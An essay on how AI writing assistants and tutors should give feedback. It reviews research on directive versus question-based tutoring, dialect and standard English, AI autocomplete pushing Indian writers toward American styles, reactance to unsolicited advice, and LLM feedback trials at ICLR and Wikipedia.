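Instructions can also preserve the student's voice. "Write down what you just said," for example, puts the student's own words on the page. Carstens and Rambiritch recorded ten tutoring sessions with first-year students at a South African university. They were interested in tutors who give plenty of direction sentence by sentence but leave the student to work out the meaning.

Counting a tutor's questions is a poor way to measure how much control the tutor has taken. Carol Severino compared two sessions with the same student, an older man called Joe who had returned to university. Henry, a high school teacher, asked closed or leading questions from the start, and they determined where the session went. Eddy, a freshman, asked how Joe felt about the paper and where he wanted to take it, which left Joe far more room to direct the session. Severino seems to have preferred Eddy's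 way, but wouldn't say which session was better.

White-Farnham, Dyehouse and Siegel Finer (2012), in *Mapping Tutorial Interactions*, tried to measure the difference more systematically. Tutors at the University of Rhode Island read transcripts of real sessions and plotted each exchange on a grid. One axis ran from directive to "facilitative", the paper's term for nondirective, and the other from a focus on the text to a focus on the writer. The tutors agreed fairly well about how directive the exchanges were. For example, 85% of them put the tutor's closing suggestion from one session in the same quarter of the grid.

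The tutors agreed much less about anything else. Eight tutors mapped a session with a student called Thelma, who was comparing two accounts of slavery, and their placements of a single exchange covered three quarters of the grid. In that exchange, Thelma said that she writes best after someone has told her what is right, what needs work and what to take out. Her tutor then told her that the argument was convincing and that a bridging paragraph might help. The tutor hadn't read one of the two books and later described the session as "complete stabs in the dark". By Carino's scale, the tutor had good reason to ask about that book but no reason to withhold an opinion about the missing transition.

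Tutors' accounts of their own methods are also unreliable. Carino reports an unpublished study in which Irene Clark asked tutors and students about their sessions, and the tutors described themselves as less directive than the students did. Part of the explanation may be embarrassment about giving instructions, which would give tutors a motive to remember them as questions. Dixon asked seventeen tutors at two centers in one university how they felt when they departed from their principles. Many mentioned guilt, though Dixon had not asked about it. One felt "like a bad tutor" after giving a student the answer. Another wrote that she had failed the student and then crossed the word out. Dixon thinks these tutors had confused putting the student first with never telling the student anything.

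If a college tells its writing tool to respond only with questions, the tool may phrase criticism as a question, such as "Have you considered whether your second paragraph supports your thesis?" The student can tell that the tool has judged that it doesn't, but not why. A plain statement would be easier to disagree with.

### Satisfaction, better drafts and better writers

Carstens and Rambiritch say that no empirical studies backed the claims of the early tutoring manuals. They also cite findings that students often find directive sessions less frustrating, and that sessions are no less successful when the tutor talks more than the student. Researchers have studied tutoring a good deal since those manuals, but much of their work measures whether people were pleased, and the meaning of "success" is unclear. Nash, Dawson and Gulozer (2018), in *Intersections between Tutorial Engagement, Directive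 Feedback, and Critical Reflection*, note that some researchers who set out to study successful sessions could only report which ones the participants thought were successful.

Thompson, Whyte and colleagues (2009), in *Examining Our Lore*, surveyed both students and tutors about their sessions and compared the results with the beliefs that centers pass on to new tutors. The plan was sensible, but the two groups were asked different questions. Tutors were asked how far the session would influence the student in beginning or revising the paper, while students were asked how far they intended to "incorporate the results" of the session. Hashlamon (2018), in *Aligning With the Center*, objects that the students' question treats them as people who take away a product. A student might reject every suggestion and, in doing so, finally understand what the paper was about. That student would have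 had to give the session a low score, even though it had gone very well by Brooks's standards.

Hashlamon reviewed thirty-three studies involving students. Eleven were about satisfaction and averaged 703 participants, but six of those framed their research as yes-or-no questions. Only nine of the thirty-three studies focused on the students' own views. In many of the others, students took part only by being recorded. Tutors describe their profession as student-centered, yet these studies contain surprisingly little about what students think tutoring does.

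In a 2011 study summarised by Nash and colleagues, Eleftheriou asked fifteen Arabic tutors and fifteen of the students they tutored what kind of help they preferred. Both groups preferred directive help with lower-order concerns and nondirective help with higher-order ones. The sample was small, and a preference for one kind of help isn't evidence that it improves learning. But the pattern makes sense. A tutor usually knows where a misplaced comma should go, but a thesis depends on what the writer believes, which the tutor can't look up.

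Nash and colleagues tracked the drafts of ten students taking a three-week summer course at a small American university. Each student had a half-hour session with a tutor, then immediately revised for at least half an hour. The researchers compared the drafts from before and just after the session with the final paper. They report on three students, chosen because all three took an active part in their sessions but their papers earned grades from A to D. The students acted on direct, straightforward advice, but ignored advice about citations unless it was explicit. They also sometimes misapplied what they had learned, or applied it too widely.

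One of the three, David, was writing about Christmas shopping. His thesis was that people should spend less on things they don't need and celebrate the true meaning of Christmas, and he worried that it wasn't strong enough. The tutor asked whether he was making a point about consumerism. David agreed, and the tutor said, "I would somewhere in your thesis mention consumerism." In the revised thesis, consumerism has turned Christmas into "a commercial holiday littered with sales and waste". This matches the rest of the paper better, and "littered" is vivid. But after the tutor suggested one word, the thesis no longer told people to change their behavior and instead described what has happened to the holiday. David may have preferred the new claim, or he may not have noticed the change.

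The tutor's other instruction was better for David's voice because the tutor chose where the new material should go but David supplied it. David had explained aloud how Christmas had changed, and the tutor told him to put what he had just said before the paragraph on Black Friday. In the passage he then wrote, he asks readers whether people give more than is necessary.

Carino describes a similar case that Jane Cogie published in 2001. A tutor named Ken told a first-year student, Janelle, that she seemed to be criticising a "stereotype". Janelle took up the word and rebuilt much of her paper around it. Carino regards this as teaching rather than plagiarism, because Janelle's use of the idea made it her own. That seems right, and it suggests a practical test. A writer who builds on a supplied term has a much better claim to it than one who just inserts it.

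The study by Nash and colleagues doesn't show whether instructions produce better drafts than questions. No group of students received only questions, the one tutor was also one of the researchers, and the three students whose sessions went equally well got very different grades. The study is more useful for showing how a tutor's sentence gets into a student's paper.

The evidence on whether tutoring makes students better writers is weaker still. Nash and colleagues cite several researchers who found that students who visited a writing center earned higher grades than those who didn't, but conscientious students may be more likely to visit. The comparison also doesn't show whether asking questions works better than giving instructions. Brooks's claim was about the next paper, which the student writes alone. To test it, researchers would have to give similar students different kinds of help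 and then compare the papers they later wrote without help. Until someone has good results from such a study, both sides are relying mainly on experience and argument.

### What an assistant should do

The evidence is thin, but the arguments support a working rule. The assistant should ask a question when the writer has the answer, and tell the writer when it knows the answer itself. It should explain the problem and leave the change to a writer who wants to learn, but it can propose the change if the writer wants a finished text. The table applies this rule to four common problems.

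| Problem in the draft | Writer wants to learn | Writer wants a finished text |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose or meaning is unclear | Ask what the writer meant | Ask what the writer meant |
| The writer doesn't know a convention | Explain it and let the writer apply it | Explain it briefly and propose wording |
| The writer knows the convention but has slipped | Mark the place and let the writer find the error | Correct it |
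| The answer depends on a local rule that the assistant doesn't know | Say so and suggest whom to ask | Say so and leave the passage unchanged |

The first row is the same in both columns because the assistant doesn't know the writer's intentions, with or without a deadline. A manager who writes that a project is "basically on schedule" may mean that it is two days late or two months late. If the assistant guesses, the sentence will be smoother but may be false.

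A writer can be an expert on one part of a draft and a novice on another. An engineer writing a first grant application knows far more than the assistant about the bridge, but possibly much less about what reviewers look for. The assistant should ask questions about the bridge and explain what reviewers look for. It can usually find out what the writer knows by asking whether they have written this kind of document before, as the better tutor did with the play review.

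A tool that only asks questions suits a fairly narrow group of writers, those who want to learn, or whose college insists on it, and who already know enough to answer. Some of the minimalist method works online. Sexton describes an online center where tutors comment in the margin without changing the text, ask students to name their two or three main concerns, and end sessions by setting tasks. But much of the method depended on having a tutor in the room, who could see that a student was stuck and change course. Also, a student who gets only questions from a college's tool can open another assistant and ask it to write the essay. So if a writer can't answer a question, or says that they don't know, the tool's next message should explain the convention behind the question, which it can do without rewriting anything.

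The difference is easiest to see in a single comment. Here is the least directive response to the page about parking:

> Your first page is about getting to the theater. What would you like it to do for someone deciding whether to see the play?

This suits a student who has written reviews before and may have a reason for the story. It would probably puzzle the freshman. A more directive comment gives the convention and leaves the decision open:

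> People read a review to find out whether to see the play, so most reviews get to the play within a few sentences. Yours gets to it on page two. You said you wanted something interesting before the serious part. You could cut the parking story to a sentence or two, or open with a moment from the play that surprised you.

That is the best choice for the freshman, who learns what reviews are for and still has an opening to write. The most directive comment makes the decision:

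> Cut the first page and start with "Oleanna is a play that will make people think."

A student newspaper contributor who has ten minutes and asks what to cut would be grateful for a direct instruction. A freshman writing a review could follow it just as easily, but would have no better idea how to start the next one.

Even the middle comment may be wrong about this draft. If the student answers that finding the parking space was the last cheerful moment of the evening, the story does connect to the play, and the assistant should help keep it.

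## Deciding which standard of English to apply

Every grammar rule belongs to a particular kind of English, so knowing a rule doesn't make it safe for an assistant to apply it to every draft. "The committee have decided" is ordinary in London but looks like a mistake in Chicago. An Indian manager who writes that a supplier "will revert by Tuesday" means the supplier will reply. In some American dialects, "Mary daddy home" is a complete sentence meaning that Mary's father is at home. An assistant that corrects any of these is choosing which English the draft should follow, and the writer may not know there was a choice.

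### The right to a dialect

The sentence about Mary's father comes from *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (1974), by the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an association of American college writing teachers. Its members voted 79 to 20 for a resolution affirming students' right to "the dialects of their nurture". According to the resolution, claiming that any one dialect is unacceptable amounts to an attempt by one social group to dominate another.

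CCCC explained the linguistics in a long background statement published with the resolution. A dialect is a variety of a language that a definable group uses, and it has rules. A child who says "two book" has a rule for plurals, in which the number marks the plural instead of "-s". "Herbert seen Hermione yesterday" means the same as "Herbert saw Hermione yesterday", and people prefer one to the other for social reasons. CCCC used the name "Edited American English" for the variety found in newspapers and most books. That variety has prestige because London became the center of English politics and trade, printers adopted London's dialect, and American schools later took prestigious New England speakers as their model.

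Writers have to learn spelling and punctuation whatever dialect they speak, because nobody picks up apostrophes by listening. For example, "they flowers" is a dialect form of "their flowers", but "there flowers" is a misspelling, which an editor can correct without taking a position on anybody's dialect.

CCCC accepted that some students need Edited American English, and did not tell teachers to stop teaching it. It objected to teachers who approved sloppy writing in that standard while condemning vigorous writing in other dialects. Later that year the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 1974), to which CCCC belongs, passed its own version, which paired the right to a dialect with teachers' responsibility to assist their students. According to NCTE, CCCC reaffirmed its statement in 2003 and 2014.

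One obvious objection to the resolution is that employers and examiners never agreed to it. CCCC's committee anticipated this and hoped that public attitudes would change, but someone applying for a job this week can't wait for that. In 1973, Allen Ballard, who had run a program at the City College of New York, accused the college's young white writing teachers of leaving Black students' grammar uncorrected out of guilt about racism. He feared that employers would then discriminate against those students. Delpit argued for direct teaching out of a similar worry.

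CCCC and Ballard disagree less than it seems. CCCC mainly claims that no dialect is inherently worse than another, and Ballard that some readers will penalise a writer for their dialect anyway. Both claims are true. The remaining dispute is over who should bear that penalty while attitudes change, and the writer has the most right to decide. If an assistant leaves "she don't" in a job application on principle and doesn't mention it, the applicant risks being penalised without having been warned. If it changes the same words in a eulogy without telling the speaker, the family may not hear the way the speaker really talks.

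### Three stances and one student

*The Sociopolitical Implications of Response to Second-Language and Second-Dialect Writing* (Severino, 1993) places teachers' responses on a spectrum. Separatists leave a writer's variety of English alone and want society to become more accepting of it. Assimilationists want the writer to produce standard academic English as soon as possible. Severino sides with accommodationists, who want the writer to learn the standard in addition to the variety they already use and to choose between them to suit the occasion.

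Severino sees a case for each stance and a risk in each. Separatists leave students unprepared for a stricter teacher or employer later. Assimilationists can disparage the student's home culture. Accommodationists tend to talk too much, overwhelming the student with conditions about what would be acceptable to whom. An assistant that explains everything it notices could easily make the same mistake.

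One of Severino's students, Michael, was an African American man in his twenties who worked as a janitor at the university and took an evening English class. He wrote a short piece on *The Diary of Anne Frank*. Severino was "stunned" by the errors, but then counted them and found that 16 of the 26 were misspellings. Others, such as "troop was" and "want" for "wanted", may have come from African American English, which doesn't require speakers to mark plurals or the past tense when the context makes them clear. Michael also wrote about the book's "footage", as if it were a film, and used "bad" to mean good.

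A strict assimilationist would have changed all of it, including "footage" and "bad", and so removed some of Michael's voice. At first Severino commented only on content, and told him that the "footage" was a nice touch. In later sessions Michael started a list of his spelling problems, and Severino taught him some rules of spelling and tense.

Michael's page also shows that errors and dialect features can be hard to tell apart. Severino suspected that Michael's pronunciation caused spellings such as "survie" for "survive", but "survie" is still a spelling error because no variety of English spells the word that way. "Want" for "wanted" is harder to classify, since it could be a feature of his dialect or an accidental mistake.

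### When the writer is still learning English

Teachers of second-language writers often worry about taking over their students' writing. *3 Ways to Avoid Appropriating Student Writing* (2016), a writing teacher's blog post, quotes the questions that Joy Reid addressed in a 1994 article subtitled "The Myths of Appropriation", including "When might I interfere with their objectives or crush their creativity?" Reid argued that this fear leads teachers to withhold help that their students need, and wanted teachers to stand in for the academic readers these students would eventually face.

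Reid had a good point, because some of the gentler methods, such as Brooks's reading aloud, may not work for these writers. *Reading an ESL Writer's Text*, by Paul Kei Matsuda and Michelle Cox, points out that second-language writers often can't hear an error because they haven't internalised the rule. They also tend to ask for help with grammar. Vallejo (2007), in *ESL Writers and Writing Center Tutoring Dynamics*, followed six international students through a semester of tutoring and found that their most frequent request was "Check my grammar". In one session, a tutor went through an essay by Sarath, a student from Sri Lanka, announcing one correction after another. Sarath contributed little beyond repeating "a few weeks" and "plural". He got the help he had asked for, but in a form unlikely to help him with his next essay.

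In *Avoiding Appropriation* (2013), Severino describes writing a short essay in Italian about a trip to Venice, after less than a year of studying the language. The teacher returned it with "a few corrections" that changed almost every sentence. The new version was more accurate and used verb tenses Severino hadn't learned yet, but it no longer sounded like Severino, who had rather liked the simple original. Severino still kept rereading the corrected essay and learning Italian from it.

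Severino agrees with Reid that tutors who treat every idiom they suggest as appropriation will only make themselves anxious. But whether an edit takes over a text depends mainly on whether the writer wanted to sound like a native speaker, helped make the changes and understood the reasons for them. The Italian teacher's edits might have delighted a doctoral student with a thesis to defend.

A tutor can edit even one sentence in many ways. Satomi, a Japanese student, wrote that in Japan "to write own names well is to represent how intelligent people are". Severino counts one real grammatical error here, which "one's own name" would fix. A tutor could go further and say that writing one's name well "represents how intelligent people are", or further still, that it "is a sign of intelligence". Each version sounds more native and less like Satomi. Severino advises working out two or three such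 options with the writer and letting the writer choose.

Yiyun Li, a Chinese-born fiction writer who tutored at the same center, wanted readers to point out everything that would sound unusual to a native speaker. Li had chosen some of these oddities to add "a little foreign-ness", and others were there because Li didn't know the usual phrase. No reader could have told which were which, so silently correcting everything would have removed the deliberate ones, and politely saying nothing would have left the accidents in.

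Tardy's *Appropriation, Ownership, and Agency* (2012) treats teacher feedback as something that writers negotiate, which corrects the view that teachers simply take over students' texts. Satomi could make "a sign of" her own, as Janelle did with "stereotype", provided that she knows it is a suggestion she can reject.

Apart from voice, Severino argues for restraint because heavy editing can misrepresent how well the writer knows the language. If an Italian university had admitted Severino because of the Venice essay, the lectures would have been incomprehensible. If an assistant learns that a piece is for a language placement test or a course application, it should warn the writer of this risk before smoothing the prose.

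### Suggestions that favor American English

If nobody chooses a standard of English, the model's suggestions may determine it. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their country since birth. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest to write without. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each on a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Suggestions of up to ten words appeared in grey as people typed, and they could press a key to accept one.

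The researchers turned each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to measure how similar the essays were. Indian and American essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To see which group's writing had shifted, the researchers compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. Indians' writing moved towards unassisted American writing more than Americans' writing moved towards unassisted Indian writing, although both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations).

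A classifier trained to guess whether an Indian or an American had written each essay was right 90.6% of the time without AI suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails asking for leave, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%. Those emails don't mention cultural topics such as food or sport, so the suggestions must have affected more than the choice of subject. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the whole change. Errors counted by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the fall among Indians was not statistically significant.

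The essays give a better idea of what went missing. An Indian participant writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, still mentioned lamps but ended with "happiness and warmth". A participant writing unaided about biryani specified the Malabar style, with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these essays, so some of the contrast may come from the writers rather than the suggestions. But the model's first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and three Indian participants chose sushi with suggestions, while none did without them.

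This experiment tested autocomplete, which influences writers before they have written the sentence, so the result may not carry over to feedback on a finished draft. It also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In the researchers' own trials, GPT-4o adapted once the text supplied an Indian context, and a complete draft supplies plenty of context. But Abdulhai and colleagues' models were given complete essays and still pushed them in a common direction. Americans in the autocomplete experiment also wrote more like one another with suggestions, so Indians were losing a regional style to a model that makes everyone's writing more alike.

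The Indian participants accepted a quarter of the suggestions in a typical task, against 19% for Americans, and finished 35% faster than Indians who wrote alone. They also altered suggestions in slightly more of their tasks than Americans did, so they were exercising some judgement. If the model had suggested Indian phrasing more often, they might have written as quickly without drifting away from that phrasing.

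### Unwelcome corrections and unwelcome imitation

Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, give reasons for caution about having an assistant copy whatever dialect it finds. They interviewed thirteen Black Americans who already used AI writing tools, and then asked each to spend three minutes typing gossip as if texting a best friend. After discussing how Google Docs had handled the text, they had ChatGPT continue the story in the same tone and vernacular.

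The participants were tired of corrections. One expected that typing "fleek", as in "on fleek" (perfect), would get the response "Did you mean flake?", and said of such tools that "it wasn't built for us". But several also disliked ChatGPT's attempts to imitate African American English. One had written that a rapper's family was "being a lil sus". ChatGPT's continuation used "ain't" three times and advised a friend to "stay woke", though the participant had used neither expression. Another participant thought the model might have learned its slang from 1970s films and called its attempt to continue her words "almost disrespectful". But one gave the model "A for effort", and two wanted tools to get better at African American English.

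Many of the same people valued these tools for making their writing more professional. Thirteen volunteers, ten of them with university degrees, are too few to show how common any of these views is, and people are especially unlikely to want standard English in a text to a best friend. But it is believable that someone would resent a correction in a text message and welcome it in a report to the board.

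Multilingual professionals often want standard English too. Severino found that advanced students, visiting scholars and faculty commonly asked to sound as native as possible because supervisors and journal editors had pressed them to. Kathy Lyons, a tutor at Iowa, thought it "wrongheaded to resist their desire" when jobs and publications were at stake. Severino would also like editors to become more tolerant of writing with an accent. An assistant has little influence over editors, but it can avoid adding to the pressure by not treating every unusual phrase as a fault.

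### Working through a draft

An assistant can begin by separating errors from features of the writer's variety of English. An error is something the writer would fix on noticing it, such as a missing word, while a feature is a form that other speakers of the variety use regularly and would defend. Some phrases from second-language writers are neither, because the writer doesn't know they are unusual. Severino gives the example of "abundant of green", which a tutor might leave or even praise in a personal essay but should query in a geography paper.

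Suppose that someone pastes in a page about a family shop and asks for help with the grammar. The page includes this sentence:

> My grandmother been running this shop since 1987, and she don't take no credit card's.

The apostrophe is an error in any dialect, so the assistant should correct it. "Been running" and "don't take no" are regular in African American English, and speakers of many other dialects say "don't take no" as well. Whether to keep them depends on the readers and on what the writer wants those readers to think. The assistant can explain this once for the whole page:

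> I changed "card's" to "cards". I left "been running" and "don't take no" alone because they're clear and you use forms like these throughout. On the shop's website, these forms could help customers feel they're hearing from the family. If this is for a loan application, the bank may read them as mistakes. The standard version would be "My grandmother has been running this shop since 1987, and she doesn't take credit cards." Which would you like for the rest of the page?

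The note describes the wording and some likely readers. It avoids assumptions about the writer's dialect or race of the kind that Basoah and colleagues' participants resented. The standard version also changes as little as possible, so it doesn't add phrases like "proudly serving the community" to the description of the grandmother.

An Indian project manager's email needs different treatment:

> The vendor will revert by Tuesday, so kindly do the needful on you're side.

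"You're" should be "your". The other phrases are normal in Indian business English, and if the email is going to a colleague in Pune, the assistant has no reason to mention them. A client in Chicago will probably work out "do the needful" but may find it old-fashioned, which the manager may not mind. "Revert" is a bigger problem, because the client could think the vendor is going back to an earlier plan. The assistant should point out this risk and suggest "reply", even to a manager who has asked to keep an Indian style.

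Sometimes the assistant can't tell whether a form is a feature. CCCC's example of an unmarked past tense, "yesterday they look at the flood damage", might turn up in a letter to an insurer:

> Yesterday they look at the flood damage and said the hole street would need new wiring.

"Hole" is a misspelling of "whole". "Look" could be a dialect form or a typing slip, and the writer's use of "said" doesn't show which, because people who leave off "-ed" often keep irregular past forms. The rest of the letter is better evidence. If every other "-ed" is in place, "look" is probably a slip. If the writer regularly leaves them off, the assistant should offer "looked" as the standard form and mention that an insurer may expect it. "Yesterday" makes the time clear; without it, the assistant would need to ask whether the inspection had already happened.

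Someone who wants a cover letter to sound professional for an American law firm has in effect chosen the standard, so the assistant can apply it without asking and list the dialect forms it changed. When neither the request nor the reader makes the standard clear, the assistant should correct errors but leave dialect forms in place and offer alternatives to them, as in the note about the shop.

The assistant should apply the writer's choice to the whole draft. If it changes "don't" to "doesn't" in one paragraph but not the next, the remaining "don't" will look like a mistake, even to a reader who would have enjoyed the dialect throughout. A writer who keeps the dialect hasn't asked for more of it, so any sentence the assistant adds should use only dialect forms already in the draft. If the shop page becomes a loan application in standard English, any quotations from the grandmother should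 stay as she said them.

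## Raising problems the writer did not ask about

The project manager who wanted to keep an Indian style never asked whether a client in Chicago would misread "revert". An assistant that raises this is giving unsolicited advice, though the manager would probably be glad of it. The manager might be less glad to hear that a message to an old colleague sounded a bit sharp.

Volunteering comments on tone is risky because tone is a large part of voice, and the writer may have chosen it carefully. But these comments can also be very useful. Writers know what they meant, so they often can't tell how a message will sound to someone who doesn't.

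### Advice that backfires

The best-known evidence that unsolicited advice can have the opposite effect is an experiment with granola bars. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania to choose among four bars, each with a taste score and a calorie count. One bar was clearly a good choice because it had a higher taste score and fewer calories than one of the others. Each student also read a strong recommendation for or against a bar, either from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from someone who had done a taste test at a shopping mall. When the magazine recommended the good bar, 71% of the students chose it, compared with 93% when the magazine recommended against it. The taste tester's opinion made no significant difference.

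Fitzsimons and Lehmann attribute this to reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the urge to recover a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. In Brehm's example, Mr. Smith usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons. One Sunday, his wife tells him he has to play because she needs him out of the house, and he finds he would much rather potter in his workshop. A writer who was about to soften an email could react the same way to being told to soften it.

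Two more experiments fit the explanation. In one, the magazine had warned students against the good bar, and 95% still chose it if they might receive the bar they picked, but only 44% did if they would get one at random. In the other, 79% of the students who scored high on a questionnaire about resenting restrictions chose the bar despite the warning, compared with 36% of those who scored low. More recently, *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reported strong support for the theory's account of how people react to advice, based on an online experiment with 955 people.

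Some of the granola groups had fewer than twenty students, and the findings about granola bars may not apply to drafts. The students could also see from the scores that the magazine's advice was odd, and the magazine gave no reason for it. But an assistant that tells someone their opening is too informal, without saying why, is in much the same position as the magazine, because it sounds like an expert, the writer probably likes the opening, and the writer has a real choice to make.

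Blaine Landis, Colin Fisher and Jochen Menges reported in 2022 that employees tend to suspect self-serving motives behind advice they didn't ask for, and are less likely to use it. Writers may be less suspicious of unrequested feedback from an AI assistant, since it isn't competing with them for a job.

An assistant can still point out errors the writer did not ask about, such as a misspelling of a client's name. The students resisted advice that contradicted a preference they already had, and correcting a misspelled name does not contradict one.

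### People who would rather know

*Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) opens with a study in which a researcher with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on her face handed out surveys on a university campus. Of the 155 people who admitted to noticing the mark, four told her. The others mostly said they hadn't wanted to seem rude or to embarrass her. Only 3% of the explanations mentioned that telling her might have helped.

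The researchers then asked 721 people, nearly all recently in full-time work, to imagine awkward situations at the office, with half noticing a colleague's problem and half having the problem themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated the colleague's wish to know at 6.16, while the second group rated their own at 7.66. The gap was wider (5.34 against 7.55) for more serious problems, such as asking aggressive questions and sounding rude in emails. It was about as wide between close friends as between strangers. People overestimated how embarrassed the colleague would be, but their bigger mistake was underestimating how useful the information would be.

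A second experiment found a similar gap in real incidents. In it, 398 people recalled a time when they, or someone they had watched, did something badly without realising it. One described a person who gave orders on a work messaging channel without realising how mean they sounded, though a few extra words would have fixed it. People who had kept quiet rated the other person's wish to know at 4.40, compared with 5.96 among people who had spoken up. People recalling their own mistakes wanted to know about equally, whether or not anyone had told them.

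Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the paper's four authors, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after an investigation into data in other papers. Abi-Esber led the analysis of these experiments, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and made their data public.

The situations Abi-Esber and colleagues studied had three things in common: the person could fix the problem, didn't know about it, and would be better off fixing it. That is a fair way to study why people hold back, but an assistant has to guess whether those conditions hold. The granola students had made a choice, while the office workers in Abi-Esber and colleagues' study didn't know that anything was wrong. An assistant looking at a curt email can't be sure whether the writer chose the tone or didn't notice it, and whether it should mention the tone depends heavily on which is true.

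### Feedback on a large scale

Several organisations have tried volunteering advice to thousands of people. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes the most careful trial, at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. The team randomly selected about half of the reviews for feedback from a system built on one of Anthropic's Claude models. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the reviewed paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

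The researchers tried not to bother reviewers unnecessarily. The system waited an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, so that the reviewer could fix typos first. One component deleted superficial or nitpicky comments, and 2,692 reviews got no comments because they didn't need any. The people who had submitted the papers never saw the feedback. Reviewers knew that it came from an AI system and could ignore it.

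Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with only 9.4% of those in the control group. Two researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 pairs. Those pairs came from reviewers who had accepted most of the advice, so they don't represent the typical case. Overall, reviewers used only 17.7% of nearly 70,000 comments. They used a larger share when they received fewer comments, although those reviews may also have been easier to fix. Reviewers who had submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise, probably in part because they were better organised.

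Thakkar and colleagues' examples also show two ways advice can enter a text. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested two questions the reviewer might ask, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. Another reviewer had called an assumption strong. The system asked why that was a problem, and the reviewer wrote a new paragraph about earlier work that had managed without the assumption. Both count as successes in the study's figures, but only the second reviewer wrote the addition. An assistant that volunteers a comment on someone's argument would do better to give the reason first and offer wording only if the writer asks.

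The trial provides little evidence about tone. Unprofessional remarks were one of the three targets, but the vast majority of the comments were requests for reviewers to be more specific.

Wikipedia has tested advice on tone through Tone Check, which uses a small language model to spot promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language before a newcomer publishes, and invites them to revise it. Wikipedia requires a neutral tone from everyone, so a newcomer can't defend calling a footballer "legendary" as a matter of voice. According to Wikipedia's *Edit check/Tone Check*, 56% of the additions that newer volunteers made to the English edition contained promotional wording of this kind, and other editors were 46.7% more likely to undo those additions than additions without it.

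In September 2025 the developers began testing Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions of Wikipedia, showing the prompt to some newcomers and not to others. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers the first two weeks. In 57% of the published edits where the prompt appeared, the newcomer dismissed it at least once. Prompted newcomers finished 66.7% of their edits, compared with 68.3% for the comparison group. Other editors undid prompted edits less often, by 5.3% on desktop computers and 19% on phones. These figures are rough because only 125 published edits had shown a prompt by then. The developers have since made the prompt a default feature on all three editions.

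A related feature, Reference Check, shows that an unrequested prompt can lead people to abandon their work. It prompts newcomers for a source when they add material without one. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* found that they became 2.2 times more likely to publish an addition that had a source and survived for 48 hours. But they also finished 10% fewer of their edits, and 24.3% fewer on phones. Some of the abandoned edits were no doubt worthless, but others probably came from people who knew something useful and didn't want to look for a citation on a small screen.

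People seem more willing to think about tone when someone else wrote the sentence. Another Wikipedia feature, Revise Tone, sends newcomers to passages in existing articles that may not sound neutral. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Revise Tone Structured Task* reports that newcomers completed these tasks 38.7% more often than ordinary copyediting tasks, with no loss of quality.

Twitter tried prompting people to reconsider offensive tweets before posting them. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports that they cancelled the tweet 9% of the time and revised it 22% of the time, but only 37% of the revisions were less offensive. So about 8% of the prompts led to a milder tweet, and in more than two thirds of cases people posted what they had already written. Prompted users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets overall. Most people who insult a stranger presumably mean to, so it isn't surprising that few changed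 the insult. The prompt may still have been worthwhile, because much of the benefit went to the targets of the insults.

Google Docs drew hostility in 2022 when it began suggesting more "inclusive" wording, such as "property owner" for "landlord". Journalists at Vice found that it flagged ordinary words but made no suggestions on an interview with a former Ku Klux Klan leader that contained racial slurs. The campaign group Big Brother Watch thought software shouldn't police people's language at all. A current model would probably make fewer silly mistakes because it can take the whole document into account, but that wouldn't answer Big Brother Watch's objection. Someone who types "landlord" nearly always means landlord and has usually given no sign of wanting advice about it.

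### A threshold for speaking up

Most of these results turn on the same few quantities, and a simple rule can combine them. Let *p* be the chance that a feature of the draft is unintended, *q* the chance that the writer would act on a comment about it, *h* the harm they would avoid by acting, and *c* the cost of one more comment. The assistant should speak if

*p* × *q* × *h* > *c*

Here *c* covers the time it takes to read the comment, any irritation, and the attention it draws away from other comments. Setting *c* to 1 lets us measure the harm *h* in comments, so a harm of 20 is one that the writer would read twenty comments to avoid. All the values below are invented to show how the rule works.

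Suppose someone asks for help shortening an email to a client, Ms. Okafor, and the email begins "Dear Ms. Okonkwo". The name is almost certainly a slip (0.95), the writer would almost certainly correct it (0.9), and sending the email with the wrong name would be embarrassing (20). The product of these values is 17.1, so the assistant should mention the error.

Suppose someone asks for a spelling check on a personal essay full of sentence fragments, such as "Not that anyone asked. Not once." The fragments are probably deliberate, the writer probably wouldn't change them, and leaving them would do little harm. With values of 0.2, 0.3 and 2, the product is 0.12, so the assistant should say nothing.

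The exact values don't matter much in either case. If the assistant were certain that the fragments were accidental, the product would rise only to 0.6. If the wrong name did a tenth of the harm, the product would still be 1.71. The rule is more useful for comments between these two cases, which a helpful assistant is most tempted to add. If writers acted on unrequested comments as rarely as the ICLR reviewers did, a problem would have to be worth nearly six comments before the assistant should raise it, even if the assistant knew it was a slip.

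"Unintended" has to cover effects as well as words. The project manager meant to write "revert" but didn't mean to mislead the client. When the problem is tone, the writer nearly always chose the words intentionally, so the assistant has to estimate whether the writer foresees how the reader will take them.

### What the rule leaves out

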